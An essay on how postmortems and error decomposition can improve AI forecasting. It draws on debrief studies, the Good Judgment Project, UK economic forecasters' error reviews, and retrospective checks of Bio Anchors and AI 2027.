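Armies, airlines and hospitals have long used a kind of postmortem called a debrief or after-action review. People who have just finished an exercise or task discuss what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what to do differently. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found large benefits from these reviews.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. The typical participant who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who didn't. Keiser and Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies of after-action reviews and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations.

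Most of these studies are about tasks very different from forecasting. A flight crew in a simulator can see within minutes what went wrong, discuss it while they remember it, and fly nearly the same exercise again that afternoon. The crew also controls much of the outcome, so a bad result usually means someone made a mistake. AI forecasters may wait years for an answer, have no control over it, and then face a different question. They can also reason well and get a bad result. The large effects in these meta-analyses are good evidence that people can learn from structured reviews when feedback is fast and clear, but little evidence of what happens when it is slow and unclear.

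The benefit of reviewing successes as well as failures may carry over to forecasting better than the averages do. In *After-event reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005), soldiers did a series of navigation exercises and, after each day, reviewed either only their failures or both their failures and successes. Those who reviewed both improved more. Before the reviews began, the soldiers had much more detailed explanations for their failures than for their successes, so discussing a success probably made them think about something they would otherwise have taken for granted.

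Forecasters have an extra reason to review their successes, because reviewing only misses gives a false picture of their judgment. Suppose someone gives a 10% probability to each of twenty events and two of them happen, which is perfect calibration. If they write postmortems on only those two, they will still find reasons why each forecast was "too low", and may start giving similar events 20%.

Successful forecasts can also mislead, as with Mayland's 2% forecast for the Millennium Prize Problems or a total that is accurate only because its errors happen to cancel. Someone who reviews only misses would overlook these cases. An organizer who can't review every question could choose some at random, perhaps giving large misses a higher chance of selection.

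### The Good Judgment Project's training

People sometimes cite the Good Judgment Project as evidence for postmortems, because postmortem analysis was on the list of principles that it taught its forecasters. The list had the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. The first six letters stood for:

- **C**omparison classes
- **H**unt for the right information
- **A**djust and update forecasts when appropriate
- **M**athematical and statistical models
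- **P**ost-mortem analysis
- **S**elect the right questions to answer

KNOW covered politics, such as the preferences of powerful people and the rules of institutions. The course took less than an hour, and the project randomly assigned forecasters to take it or not. Chang and colleagues report that it improved Brier scores every year:

| Year | Trained forecasters | Untrained forecasters | Improvement | Postmortems on the list |
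|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (probability course) | 119 | 152 | 10% | No |
| 1 (scenario course) | 113 | 152 | 11% | No |
| 2 | 205 | 194 | 12% | No |
| 3 | 97 | 116 | 6% | Yes |
| 4 | 102 | 131 | 7% | Yes |

The paper's summary gives the range as 6 to 11%, although its figure for the second year is 12%. This is impressive for such a short course, but the comparison includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If the course affected who attempted that many, the two groups were no longer equivalent.

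The benefit of training was clearest among people who had taken part in the project before. Trained veterans scored 13% better than untrained ones in the second year and 9% better in the third. Among newcomers, the differences were 10%, 3% and 7% in years two to four, and none was statistically significant on its own. This makes it less surprising that Karvetski and colleagues found almost no difference between trained and untrained newcomers.

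None of the improvement can be credited to postmortems. The course had its largest effects before the third year, when the project changed the P in CHAMPS KNOW from "predictable biases" to "post-mortem analysis". The third year also brought new recruits, a new format and the whole KNOW section, so the smaller effects don't show that postmortems did harm. Every trained forecaster got the entire list, so the experiment could only test the list as a whole. Chang and colleagues say that they designed it to win the tournament, not to find out which parts worked.

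In the project's fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. They ticked "post-mortem analysis" for only 88 of 6,714 explanations. The forecasts with those 88 explanations had an average score of 1.04, by far the worst of any principle. Forecasts whose explanations used comparison classes had the best average, 0.17.

Chang and colleagues think the postmortem score was so bad because people usually write postmortems after a forecast has gone wrong. If so, the bad forecast led to the postmortem rather than the reverse. A fair comparison would use the same forecasters' next forecasts, but even then, people who choose to write postmortems may be unusually conscientious or may have recently had a run of bad luck. To find out whether postmortems help, an organizer would have to give everyone the same training and score feedback,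 ask a randomly chosen half to write postmortems, and compare the two halves on new questions.

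## What a miss can show about a model of AI progress

Postmortems may show other people which belief about AI was wrong, even if they don't make anyone a better forecaster. To find that belief, a reviewer first has to rule out more ordinary explanations for the miss.

### Five causes of a miss

The earlier example forecast that a chatbot would earn $10 billion a year, with 5% of its 1 billion users paying $200 each. Suppose the forecaster's range was $6 billion to $16 billion, and actual revenue is $30 billion.

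| Cause | What might have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in calculation | The forecaster's notes say 15% will pay, but the spreadsheet says 5%. | Redo the calculation from the notes. |
| Question that measured something else | The question also counted advertising revenue. | Compare the resolution criteria with the rationale. |
| Wrong input | The chatbot had 3 billion users. | Put the true number into the same formula. |
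| Wrong structure | Most of the money came from companies that paid by usage, which the formula leaves out. | See whether the formula still fails with the true inputs. |
| Chance | A large rival suddenly closed and its customers switched. | See how often the forecaster's other ranges failed, and whether other methods missed too. |

Working down the table in order makes sense because the first two checks take minutes and require no knowledge of AI. A reviewer who skips them may mistake a typing error for a flaw in the theory. The next two checks are possible only if someone has measured the inputs.

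A wrong model structure and chance are the hardest causes of a miss to tell apart, because in both cases the forecast is still off after the reviewer has corrected everything else. One miss is rarely enough to show which was responsible. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance, at least one will happen 65% of the time, but three or more will happen only 7% of the time. So one surprise in ten is normal, but three suggest a bad model, unless all three had the same cause.

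### A miss tests several assumptions at once

To predict a benchmark score or a revenue figure from a theory of AI progress, a forecaster also needs inputs, an interpretation of the question, and an assumption that nothing unusual will happen. If the forecast fails, the theory or at least one of these additions was wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

People can reasonably draw opposite lessons from the same miss. Suppose two forecasters expect a high benchmark score because they believe that scores rise with computing power and that spending on computing power will double. The first is 90% sure of the theory about scores and 60% sure of the spending, while the second is 60% sure of the theory and 90% sure of the spending. If both beliefs are true, the score will certainly be high, and if either is false, it has a 50% chance of being low. After a low score, the first forecaster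 should mainly doubt that spending doubled, and the second should mainly doubt the theory.

The score turns out low. By the rules of probability, the first forecaster should still be 78% sure of the theory, while the second should be only 13% sure. Both reasoned correctly, but they disagree about the theory more than before. Measuring spending could resolve the disagreement. If spending did double, the theory was wrong, and the first forecaster can no longer attribute the low score to a shortfall in spending.

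The *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK government's official economic forecasts, describes a miss that nobody could trace to one assumption. In October 2024 the office forecast that the economy would grow by 2% in 2025, but it grew by 1.4%. The office may have been too optimistic about the economy in general or about the effects of the new budget. Possible reasons include US trade policy, higher energy prices, a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and the office counting some government spending twice because that spending was already affecting the data. Comparing the components of GDP with the forecast didn't reveal a clear cause, partly because statisticians had revised the earlier figures.

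The miss was still evidence in one dispute. Critics had argued that the office underestimated how much extra government spending increases demand. If so, growth should have been higher than forecast, other things being equal. Instead, it fell short by about as much as the whole boost to demand that the office had expected from the budget. The office concluded that its estimate was unlikely to have been too low, though something else could have reduced growth by more than the shortfall.

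### Comparing two models

A reviewer who can't tell which assumption failed can still work out how strongly the outcome favors one model over another. The rule is:

odds after = odds before × (probability model 1 gave to the outcome ÷ probability model 2 gave to it)

Tetlock used the same rule to calculate how much his experts should have changed their minds. The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. It works even if both models gave the outcome a low probability, since a model that gave it 10% gains on one that gave it 2%. Being hard to refute doesn't help a vague model, because it spreads its probability over many outcomes and can't give much to the one that happens.

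When the forecast is of a quantity, both models should give a probability for the same narrow range. Suppose an AI system scores 70% on a test, where one model expected 65% to 75% and the other expected 95% or more. If the reviewer compares the probabilities they gave to "at least 70%", the second model looks better, even though the first was right.

Some questions are informative only if they resolve one way. One XPT question for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and domain experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* A yes would favor the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would favor the superforecasters by a factor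 of only about 1.09 (99 ÷ 91).

Four other XPT questions about AI have resolved. Three were about language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

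| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Every outcome favors the experts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so someone who started by trusting the groups equally would end up 98% sure that the experts had the better view of AI.

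However, multiplying the ratios is valid only if the outcomes were independent, and they clearly weren't. The same general improvement in language models raised all the scores, and someone who underestimated it would probably have been wrong on every question. Independence would also mean that the experts gave all four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 500, and the superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. Few people in either group would have accepted those odds. If the four results count as only one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3, and the reader should be about 74% sure.

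The true figure is somewhere in between, and finding it would require conditional forecasts. For example, superforecasters might have said that if MATH scores rose that fast, the MMLU result would have a 40% chance, while experts might have said 60%. The second ratio would then be 1.5 instead of 3.5. The same applies to any questions about AI that share a cause.

### Groups are not models

Even a ratio of 65 would show only that one group did better than another. Domain experts and superforecasters each disagree among themselves about what drives AI progress. Some may have extended a trend, while others may have reasoned from computing power or trusted their sense of the field, so the ratio wouldn't show which method led to the better forecasts.

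Forecasts of the inputs would help. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the participants' views with the numbers that the research group Epoch AI used in a model based on computing power:

| Expected yearly growth | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times | 1.6 to 4.5 times |
| Spending on training | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% | 34% to 91% |

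The "experts" here include people from outside AI. If we combine the two rows and ignore cheaper chips, effective computing power would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 a year for superforecasters, 1.5 to 2.0 for experts, and 2.2 to 8.6 for Epoch. All three could agree completely on how computing power turns into ability and still make very different forecasts. If spending grew much faster than the participants expected, that wrong input might explain their misses on benchmarks. To confirm this, a reviewer would have to know that the participants used those inputs to forecast the scores, and then see what the same method predicts with the correct inputs.

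An earlier experiment had a similar result to the XPT. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks, including MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. Superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind were furthest off, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. This makes it less likely that the XPT result was a fluke, but the two tests aren't independent, because they overlap in time and subject.

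### How far a good record carries

The experts' advantage on AI didn't make them better forecasters overall. Across the XPT's 38 resolved questions, the gap between its most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate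 for climate. If so, the AI results are weaker evidence of how well the experts understood AI than the ratios suggest.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that move slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change method, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

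If a detailed theory of AI and a straight-line extrapolation make the same correct forecast, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the success is not evidence for the theory over the extrapolation.

Correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were also all close to zero, so we can't use these scores to settle the two groups' disagreement about human extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check again when more questions resolve in 2030.

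Skill may not carry over from one kind of AI question to another. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that some people earned a reputation for forecasting AI by extending trends in capabilities, and that this method doesn't work for politics or culture. The main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, then AI agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But he also predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, both of which Nardo counts as wrong.

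This is suggestive but not a strong test. Nardo relies mainly on scenarios that Kokotajlo wrote or helped to write, and most of the claims in them came without probabilities, so there is no ratio to calculate. The political claims may also have been bolder than the technical ones. Still, a good record on benchmarks might not help with the questions Nardo lists as open, such as whether the US and China will negotiate over AI and whether job losses will cause a populist backlash.

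Nardo's impression is that Kokotajlo's group now treats the political response to AI as an assumption from outside its model. That is reasonable, but a reviewer then has to separate misses caused by politics from misses caused by the model. Official economic forecasters face the same problem every year and have a routine for it.

### How economic forecasters divide their errors

The law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to assess its forecasts at least once a year. It divides misses in its tax and spending forecasts into four parts:

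- **policy changes** announced after the forecast
- **economic factors**, such as wages or inflation that differed from the forecast
- **classification changes**, when statisticians move an item into or out of the public sector
- **forecasting differences**, which are whatever remains, including faults in the tax and spending models

Government revenue in the financial year 2024-25 was £35 billion higher than the office had forecast in March 2023. Economic factors raised revenue by £68 billion relative to the forecast, mainly because earnings and employment were higher than expected. Tax cuts and other policy changes lowered it by £22 billion, and the office's own forecasting differences by £10 billion. Classification changes had little effect.

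The next year's forecast looks much better only because economic factors added £20 billion to revenue and forecasting differences took away the same amount, leaving revenue almost exactly as expected.

The office also finds less interesting causes of a miss in its reviews. Officials moved about £45 billion of funding for Scotland from one budget category to another, which explains more than half of the miss on departmental spending but didn't change total spending. A correction to the office's model of debt interest reduced the forecast cost by about £5 billion. The office distinguishes "genuine errors", which it would have fixed if it had noticed them in time, from other differences between forecast and outcome.

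Sorting a miss into the four categories still takes some judgment. The £68 billion was a wrong input to the office's tax models, but it came mostly from the office's own forecast of the economy, so a reviewer of that forecast might call it a wrong structure. For some taxes, the office can't calculate the effect of the economy directly, so it assumes that revenue rises by 1.1% for every 1% of economic growth. If that assumption is wrong, part of the miss ends up in the wrong category.

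The Bank of England also has to separate errors in outside assumptions from faults in its models. For its inflation forecasts, it takes future energy prices and interest rates from financial markets and government policy from official plans. After large misses in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked the former US central bank chair Ben Bernanke to review its methods. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended dividing past errors into parts due to outside assumptions, models and human judgment.

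Learning about a model from a miss requires a record of the judgments added to it. The Bank of England's staff and policymakers often adjust their models' results by hand, and each new forecast starts from the previous one. Bernanke warned that repeated adjustments can hide a fault in the underlying model. AI forecasters can easily hide faults in the same way. Someone who extends a trend and then adds a little every year "because progress might be speeding up" may be using the wrong trend.

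The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) applies some of this advice. In late 2022, inflation was 8.2 percentage points higher than the Bank had forecast in August 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine drove up energy prices. Staff reran the forecast with actual energy prices, which explained about 4 points of the miss. Higher export prices in other countries explained almost 1 point under the Bank's usual assumptions. Companies also passed on these costs faster and more fully than usual, which explained perhaps another 2 points.

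Those last 2 points are closer to a structural error than a wrong input, because the usual rule for how foreign prices affect British ones didn't hold. The 4 points for energy aren't purely an input error either, because staff reran the forecast with a newer model that handles energy better than their 2021 model. The best way to separate the two kinds of error is to put the true inputs into the old model and change nothing else, as the Bank did for some of its other forecasts.

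Since mid-2021, inflation has averaged nearly 2 percentage points higher than the Bank of England forecast two years ahead, and errors in its assumptions about outside conditions explain little of the gap. Energy prices fell further after their peak than the Bank expected, which should have lowered inflation. The Bank thinks workers probably won higher wages in response to rising prices, which then kept prices rising, and that its forecasts underestimated this effect.

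With enough forecasts, reviewers can also test a single link in a model. If inflation tends to be higher than forecast when the Bank has correctly predicted a rise in wages, the Bank must be underestimating the effect of wages on prices. A study of the Bank's forecasts from 2011 to 2024 found signs of this, though the result is sensitive to the choice of years. Reviewers of AI forecasts could similarly check whether revenue forecasts are too low when forecasters correctly predict a jump in benchmark scores.

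The Bank judges whether it was unlucky by comparing its forecasts with those of simple statistical models and outside forecasters, which face the same surprises. The typical error in its one-year inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 3.7 in 2022–2025, but the others' forecasts also became less accurate. None was consistently better than the Bank's over the decade. Much of the Bank's loss of accuracy was therefore probably due to a harder period, or to mistakes that everyone made.

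In *Learning from forecast errors*, Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026) describe the methods behind the Bank's report and caution that none of them alone is likely to show definitively what caused a miss.

### What AI forecasting lacks

Most AI forecasts are personal judgments, so a reviewer can't rerun them with different inputs. Asking forecasters what they would have predicted if they had known how much companies would spend on chips invites hindsight bias. A written formula avoids this problem because anyone can change the spending figure, keep the other inputs the same, and recalculate the forecast.

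AI forecasters also seldom list their assumptions about outside events, such as no new regulation, no war over Taiwan and a steady supply of chips. Without such a list, a reviewer can't judge a forecaster's claim that an outside event caused the miss.

AI forecasting also lacks long records. The Bank has forecast inflation every quarter for decades, and its evaluation data includes about two million records of forecasts and of the statistics as they stood at the time. AI benchmarks often stop being useful within a few years because the best systems get nearly everything right, and surveys then switch to new ones. Reviewers therefore have few repeated forecasts of the same quantity, which they need to tell whether a miss came from chance or a bad model.

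*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These tournaments would provide many more resolved questions. But they would still compare groups of people, so they would have the same limitation as the XPT unless the organizers also recorded which model of AI progress each person used.

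Software is a smaller obstacle, because Abiry and colleagues have released the Bank's evaluation program for anyone to use, and it can handle forecasts from other fields. The program runs statistical tests of accuracy and bias, but it does not trace a particular miss to energy prices or wages. The Bank's staff still need a model they can rerun and a record of their original assumptions to do that.

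## Bio Anchors and AI 2027 checked part by part

Bio Anchors is one of the few forecasts of AI progress with a formula that reviewers can rerun using corrected inputs. Ajeya Cotra wrote it in 2020 to estimate when *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive, and her median date was in the early 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the calculation and found that most of its assumptions had held up, but that the date now looked about twenty years too late.

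### How Bio Anchors reached its date

Bio Anchors forecasts from computing power, so its date is the year when developers can afford the computation that training requires. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains how Cotra estimated that requirement. She started with how much computation the human brain does, then asked how many calculations it would take, with 2020 algorithms, to train a neural network that does as much.

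The training requirement involves the most guesswork. Cotra estimated it with a weighted average of several biological comparisons, the "anchors" of the title. One was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Others were based on a network about as powerful as a human brain that had to plan anywhere from seconds to years ahead. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that Cotra also allowed for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough with 2020 algorithms.

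GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations to train. Alexander describes the distance from there to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Better algorithms and bigger training runs both help to close it, so forecasters multiply them together and call the result *effective* computing power. If it grows by a constant factor every year, then

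years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

### Which growth rates were wrong

Alexander's review relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which checked a 2023 model by Tom Davidson. Davidson's model extended Bio Anchors to include AI's own contribution to AI research, but most of the criticisms apply to both. Crox compared the assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's estimates from data on real AI systems.

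| Yearly growth | Cotra | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing power in the largest training run | 1.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computing power | 2.4 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra's estimate that physical computing power would grow 1.8 times a year assumes that spending grows 1.4 times a year and that computation per dollar grows 1.3 times. Astral Codex Ten calls both of these figures "pretty close" and attributes the forecast's error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at 30% a year and Epoch at 200%. But the spending and computation-per-dollar figures were both a little low, and Cotra also left out the increasing length of training runs. Together, these smaller errors made the estimated growth in physical computing power too low by a factor of two every year.

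The formula shows how much each error mattered:

| Growth rates used | Effective growth per year | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4 times | 32 | 2052 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch's physical computing power | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch's algorithmic progress | 5.5 times | 16 | 2036 |
| Epoch's | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

This simplified version uses one training requirement instead of Cotra's wide range, but it comes close to the original median. Alexander writes that Cotra expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year. This seems to be a mix-up, since 3.6 is Epoch's figure for physical computing power alone. At 3.6 times a year, the gap would take about 22 years to close, and the forecast would have been the early 2040s.

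Two estimates contributed substantially to the 20-year error, although Alexander concludes that one badly estimated parameter can ruin a whole project. Correcting algorithmic progress alone removes 16 of the 20 years, and correcting physical computing power alone removes 14. These reductions overlap, so a reviewer who tested only one correction could easily attribute nearly all the error to that part. On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about 55% of the shortfall in growth and physical computing power for about 45%.

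Epoch's numbers are also estimates. Its earlier range for algorithmic progress was 1.6 to 4.5 times a year, which gives 10 to 16 years if physical computing power grows 3.6 times a year. Cotra's figure for algorithms, 1.3 times a year, is below Epoch's range.

### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote down the reasoning behind each input, so we can see how the estimate of algorithmic progress went wrong. The estimate relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required for the same performance therefore halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

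Cotra then deliberately assumed slower progress than this. Nobody had trained a transformative AI, so researchers could not work directly on making it cheaper to train, as they can for a narrow task with a clear benchmark. Transformative AI might also require progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. Cotra added that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would want to adjust in the opposite direction.

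Without that adjustment, effective computing power would have grown about 3.1 times a year, and the date would have been around 2045. So the judgment call added about seven years, and the rest of the error in algorithmic progress came from relying on the paper at all. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task. It's fast at the frontier and slow on tasks that have become easy, such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements.

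Cotra had also warned readers about this part. The report says, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," and Cotra had spent less time on this component than on any of the other three main ones. A forecaster can't study everything equally, but a quick calculation like the one above would have shown that this component could move the date by more than a decade.

### What the critics saw

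The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist came closest to finding the fault, pointing out almost in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complaining that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". The blogger's broader point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses, was correct. The main objection was that the whole model depended on Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward cheaper and more powerful chips, but that hasn't turned out to be the problem.

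Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. Hobbhahn also thought the forecast was overconfident because the model used single values for uncertain growth rates. This helps explain why Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. If Cotra had given even a 20% chance to algorithms improving threefold every year, a fifth of the forecast would have centered on the mid-2030s.

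Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method because he distrusted the biological comparisons and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander found no sign of such an approach by February 2026. The closest thing was the models introduced in 2024 that do more computation while answering. They sped up the growth of METR's time horizons but probably had little effect on a gap of twelve orders of magnitude.

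Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought even if existing methods would have taken until the 2050s, because researchers would find better ones first. Alexander gives him credit for this, and it does look right that Cotra's forecast was too late. But the argument covered both fast progress with existing methods and a switch to new ones, and he gave no probability for either, so it deserves less credit than a forecast of one or the other.

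One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested, without accusing anyone of dishonesty, that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, so no single parameter was to blame. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have changed another number to keep the date sounding reasonable. Her written reasons can't rule this out, since a forecaster who knows the answer while choosing the inputs may adjust them without noticing. Recording the inputs before calculating the result would provide much better evidence that they weren't adjusted to fit it.

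### What nobody has tested

All of these checks are about how fast computing power grew. Nobody has been able to check how much of it transformative AI requires. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that estimating this requirement was the hard part, that Cotra got it seriously wrong, and that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method therefore stands.

Alexander is more forgiving. METR's results suggest that transformative AI must plan more than a few seconds ahead, because AI systems have passed that point without becoming transformative. It probably doesn't need to plan years ahead, since people can split most long projects into shorter tasks. That leaves the anchors in between, and removing all the others barely changes the forecast date because the very high and very low ones cancel out. Alexander can't tell whether this was good design or luck.

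The untested requirement also affects the corrected date. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives about 2030 with Epoch's growth rates, but Crox also lowered the training requirement. Crox judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 1% to 10% of AI research tasks, which in Davidson's model meant that full automation needed nearly 10,000 times less computation than Davidson had assumed. The faster growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement moved it the rest of the way to about 2030.

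Bio Anchors' date hasn't been proven wrong yet either, since the 2050s are a long way off. Reviewers think it was wrong partly because the growth rates were wrong, which is solid evidence, and partly because other forecasters now give earlier dates, though those forecasters could also be mistaken. If transformative AI needs far more computation than anyone now expects, Cotra's date could be about right despite the wrong growth rates.

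### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a scenario, which gives reviewers a sequence of events to check. It describes how AI might develop from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027, its AI systems then speed up AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.

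Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo and coauthor Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* expresses the result as a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication. Dividing two months by six gives a pace of about a third on this measure.

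The authors' overall figure was about 65%, which combined very different results:

- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- Computing power was mostly on pace, although the authors doubted that any company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5 in early 2025.
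- The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was far behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was to begin with.

Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that AI's speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate, and that the 65% average came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centers. This is a serious objection, because everything that happens in 2027 in the scenario depends on that speed-up, but it is only one of several measures in the average.

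The result also depends on how the grader averages. Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged within categories, such as revenue or computing power, and then across them, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They didn't want computing power, the subject of seven of the fifteen predictions, to dominate the result, because they were more uncertain about what AI could do with a given amount of it than about the amount itself.

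That is a sensible reason, but the choice makes a big difference. The scenario's takeoff starts about 21 months after publication. At a pace of 84% it would start around May 2027, and at 58% around April 2028. Using 65%, the authors projected a takeoff lasting from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff.

METR's time horizons at 80% reliability were growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of AI 2027's April 2025 model in which coding is automated on the scenario's schedule. But AI 2027 included a graph that mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and the same growth was only 0.66 times the pace on that graph. Someone who had only the graph would have concluded that AI was well behind schedule, when the underlying model was almost exactly right. A reviewer needs the calculation as well as the graph to catch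 such an error.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an independent review, found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and put reality "roughly one month behind". An event predicted for five months after publication that takes six implies a pace of 83%. That is faster than 65%, but if it continued for the whole scenario, the delay would grow to more than six months.

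Even if the 65% grade were perfectly accurate, it wouldn't show that the authors had been too optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the takeoff was 2028 at publication, and the other authors' medians were later. They chose 2027 because Kokotajlo considered it the most likely year. Starting from April 2025, a takeoff in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027 means progress at about 0.7 times the scenario's pace, so the February grade was very close to what Kokotajlo's median implied.

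### From 65% to 75%

In July 2026 the authors added a note to the February post saying that the pace now looked more like 75%. In August they gave a range of 70% to 90% and again used 75%. Progress had sped up in some areas, but they had also changed what they graded. They dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses, and began grading the speed-up inside AI companies separately from the speed-up available to the public.

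Dropping an expired prediction makes sense when the goal is to measure the current pace. But readers then can't tell from the two totals how much of the improvement from 65% to 75% came from AI and how much from the new list. Grading the August data with February's list would separate the two effects.

The August review also found some clear misses. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but this hadn't happened. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey the authors had chosen to measure it. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them to be getting much more attention. They may be right, but people who work on AI all day can't easily judge how much everyone else thinks about it.

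### How the authors' own forecasts moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Their forecasts got later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. They mostly track the *Automated Coder*, the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

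By April 2026 the medians had moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. METR had published an improved version of its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from 5.5 for both. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

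These reasons are specific enough for a later reviewer to check, though some can be checked better than others. METR will keep measuring the doubling time, but nobody can measure the required time horizon until an Automated Coder exists. With a doubling time of 4 months, cutting the required horizon from three years to one makes the forecast date about 6 months earlier.

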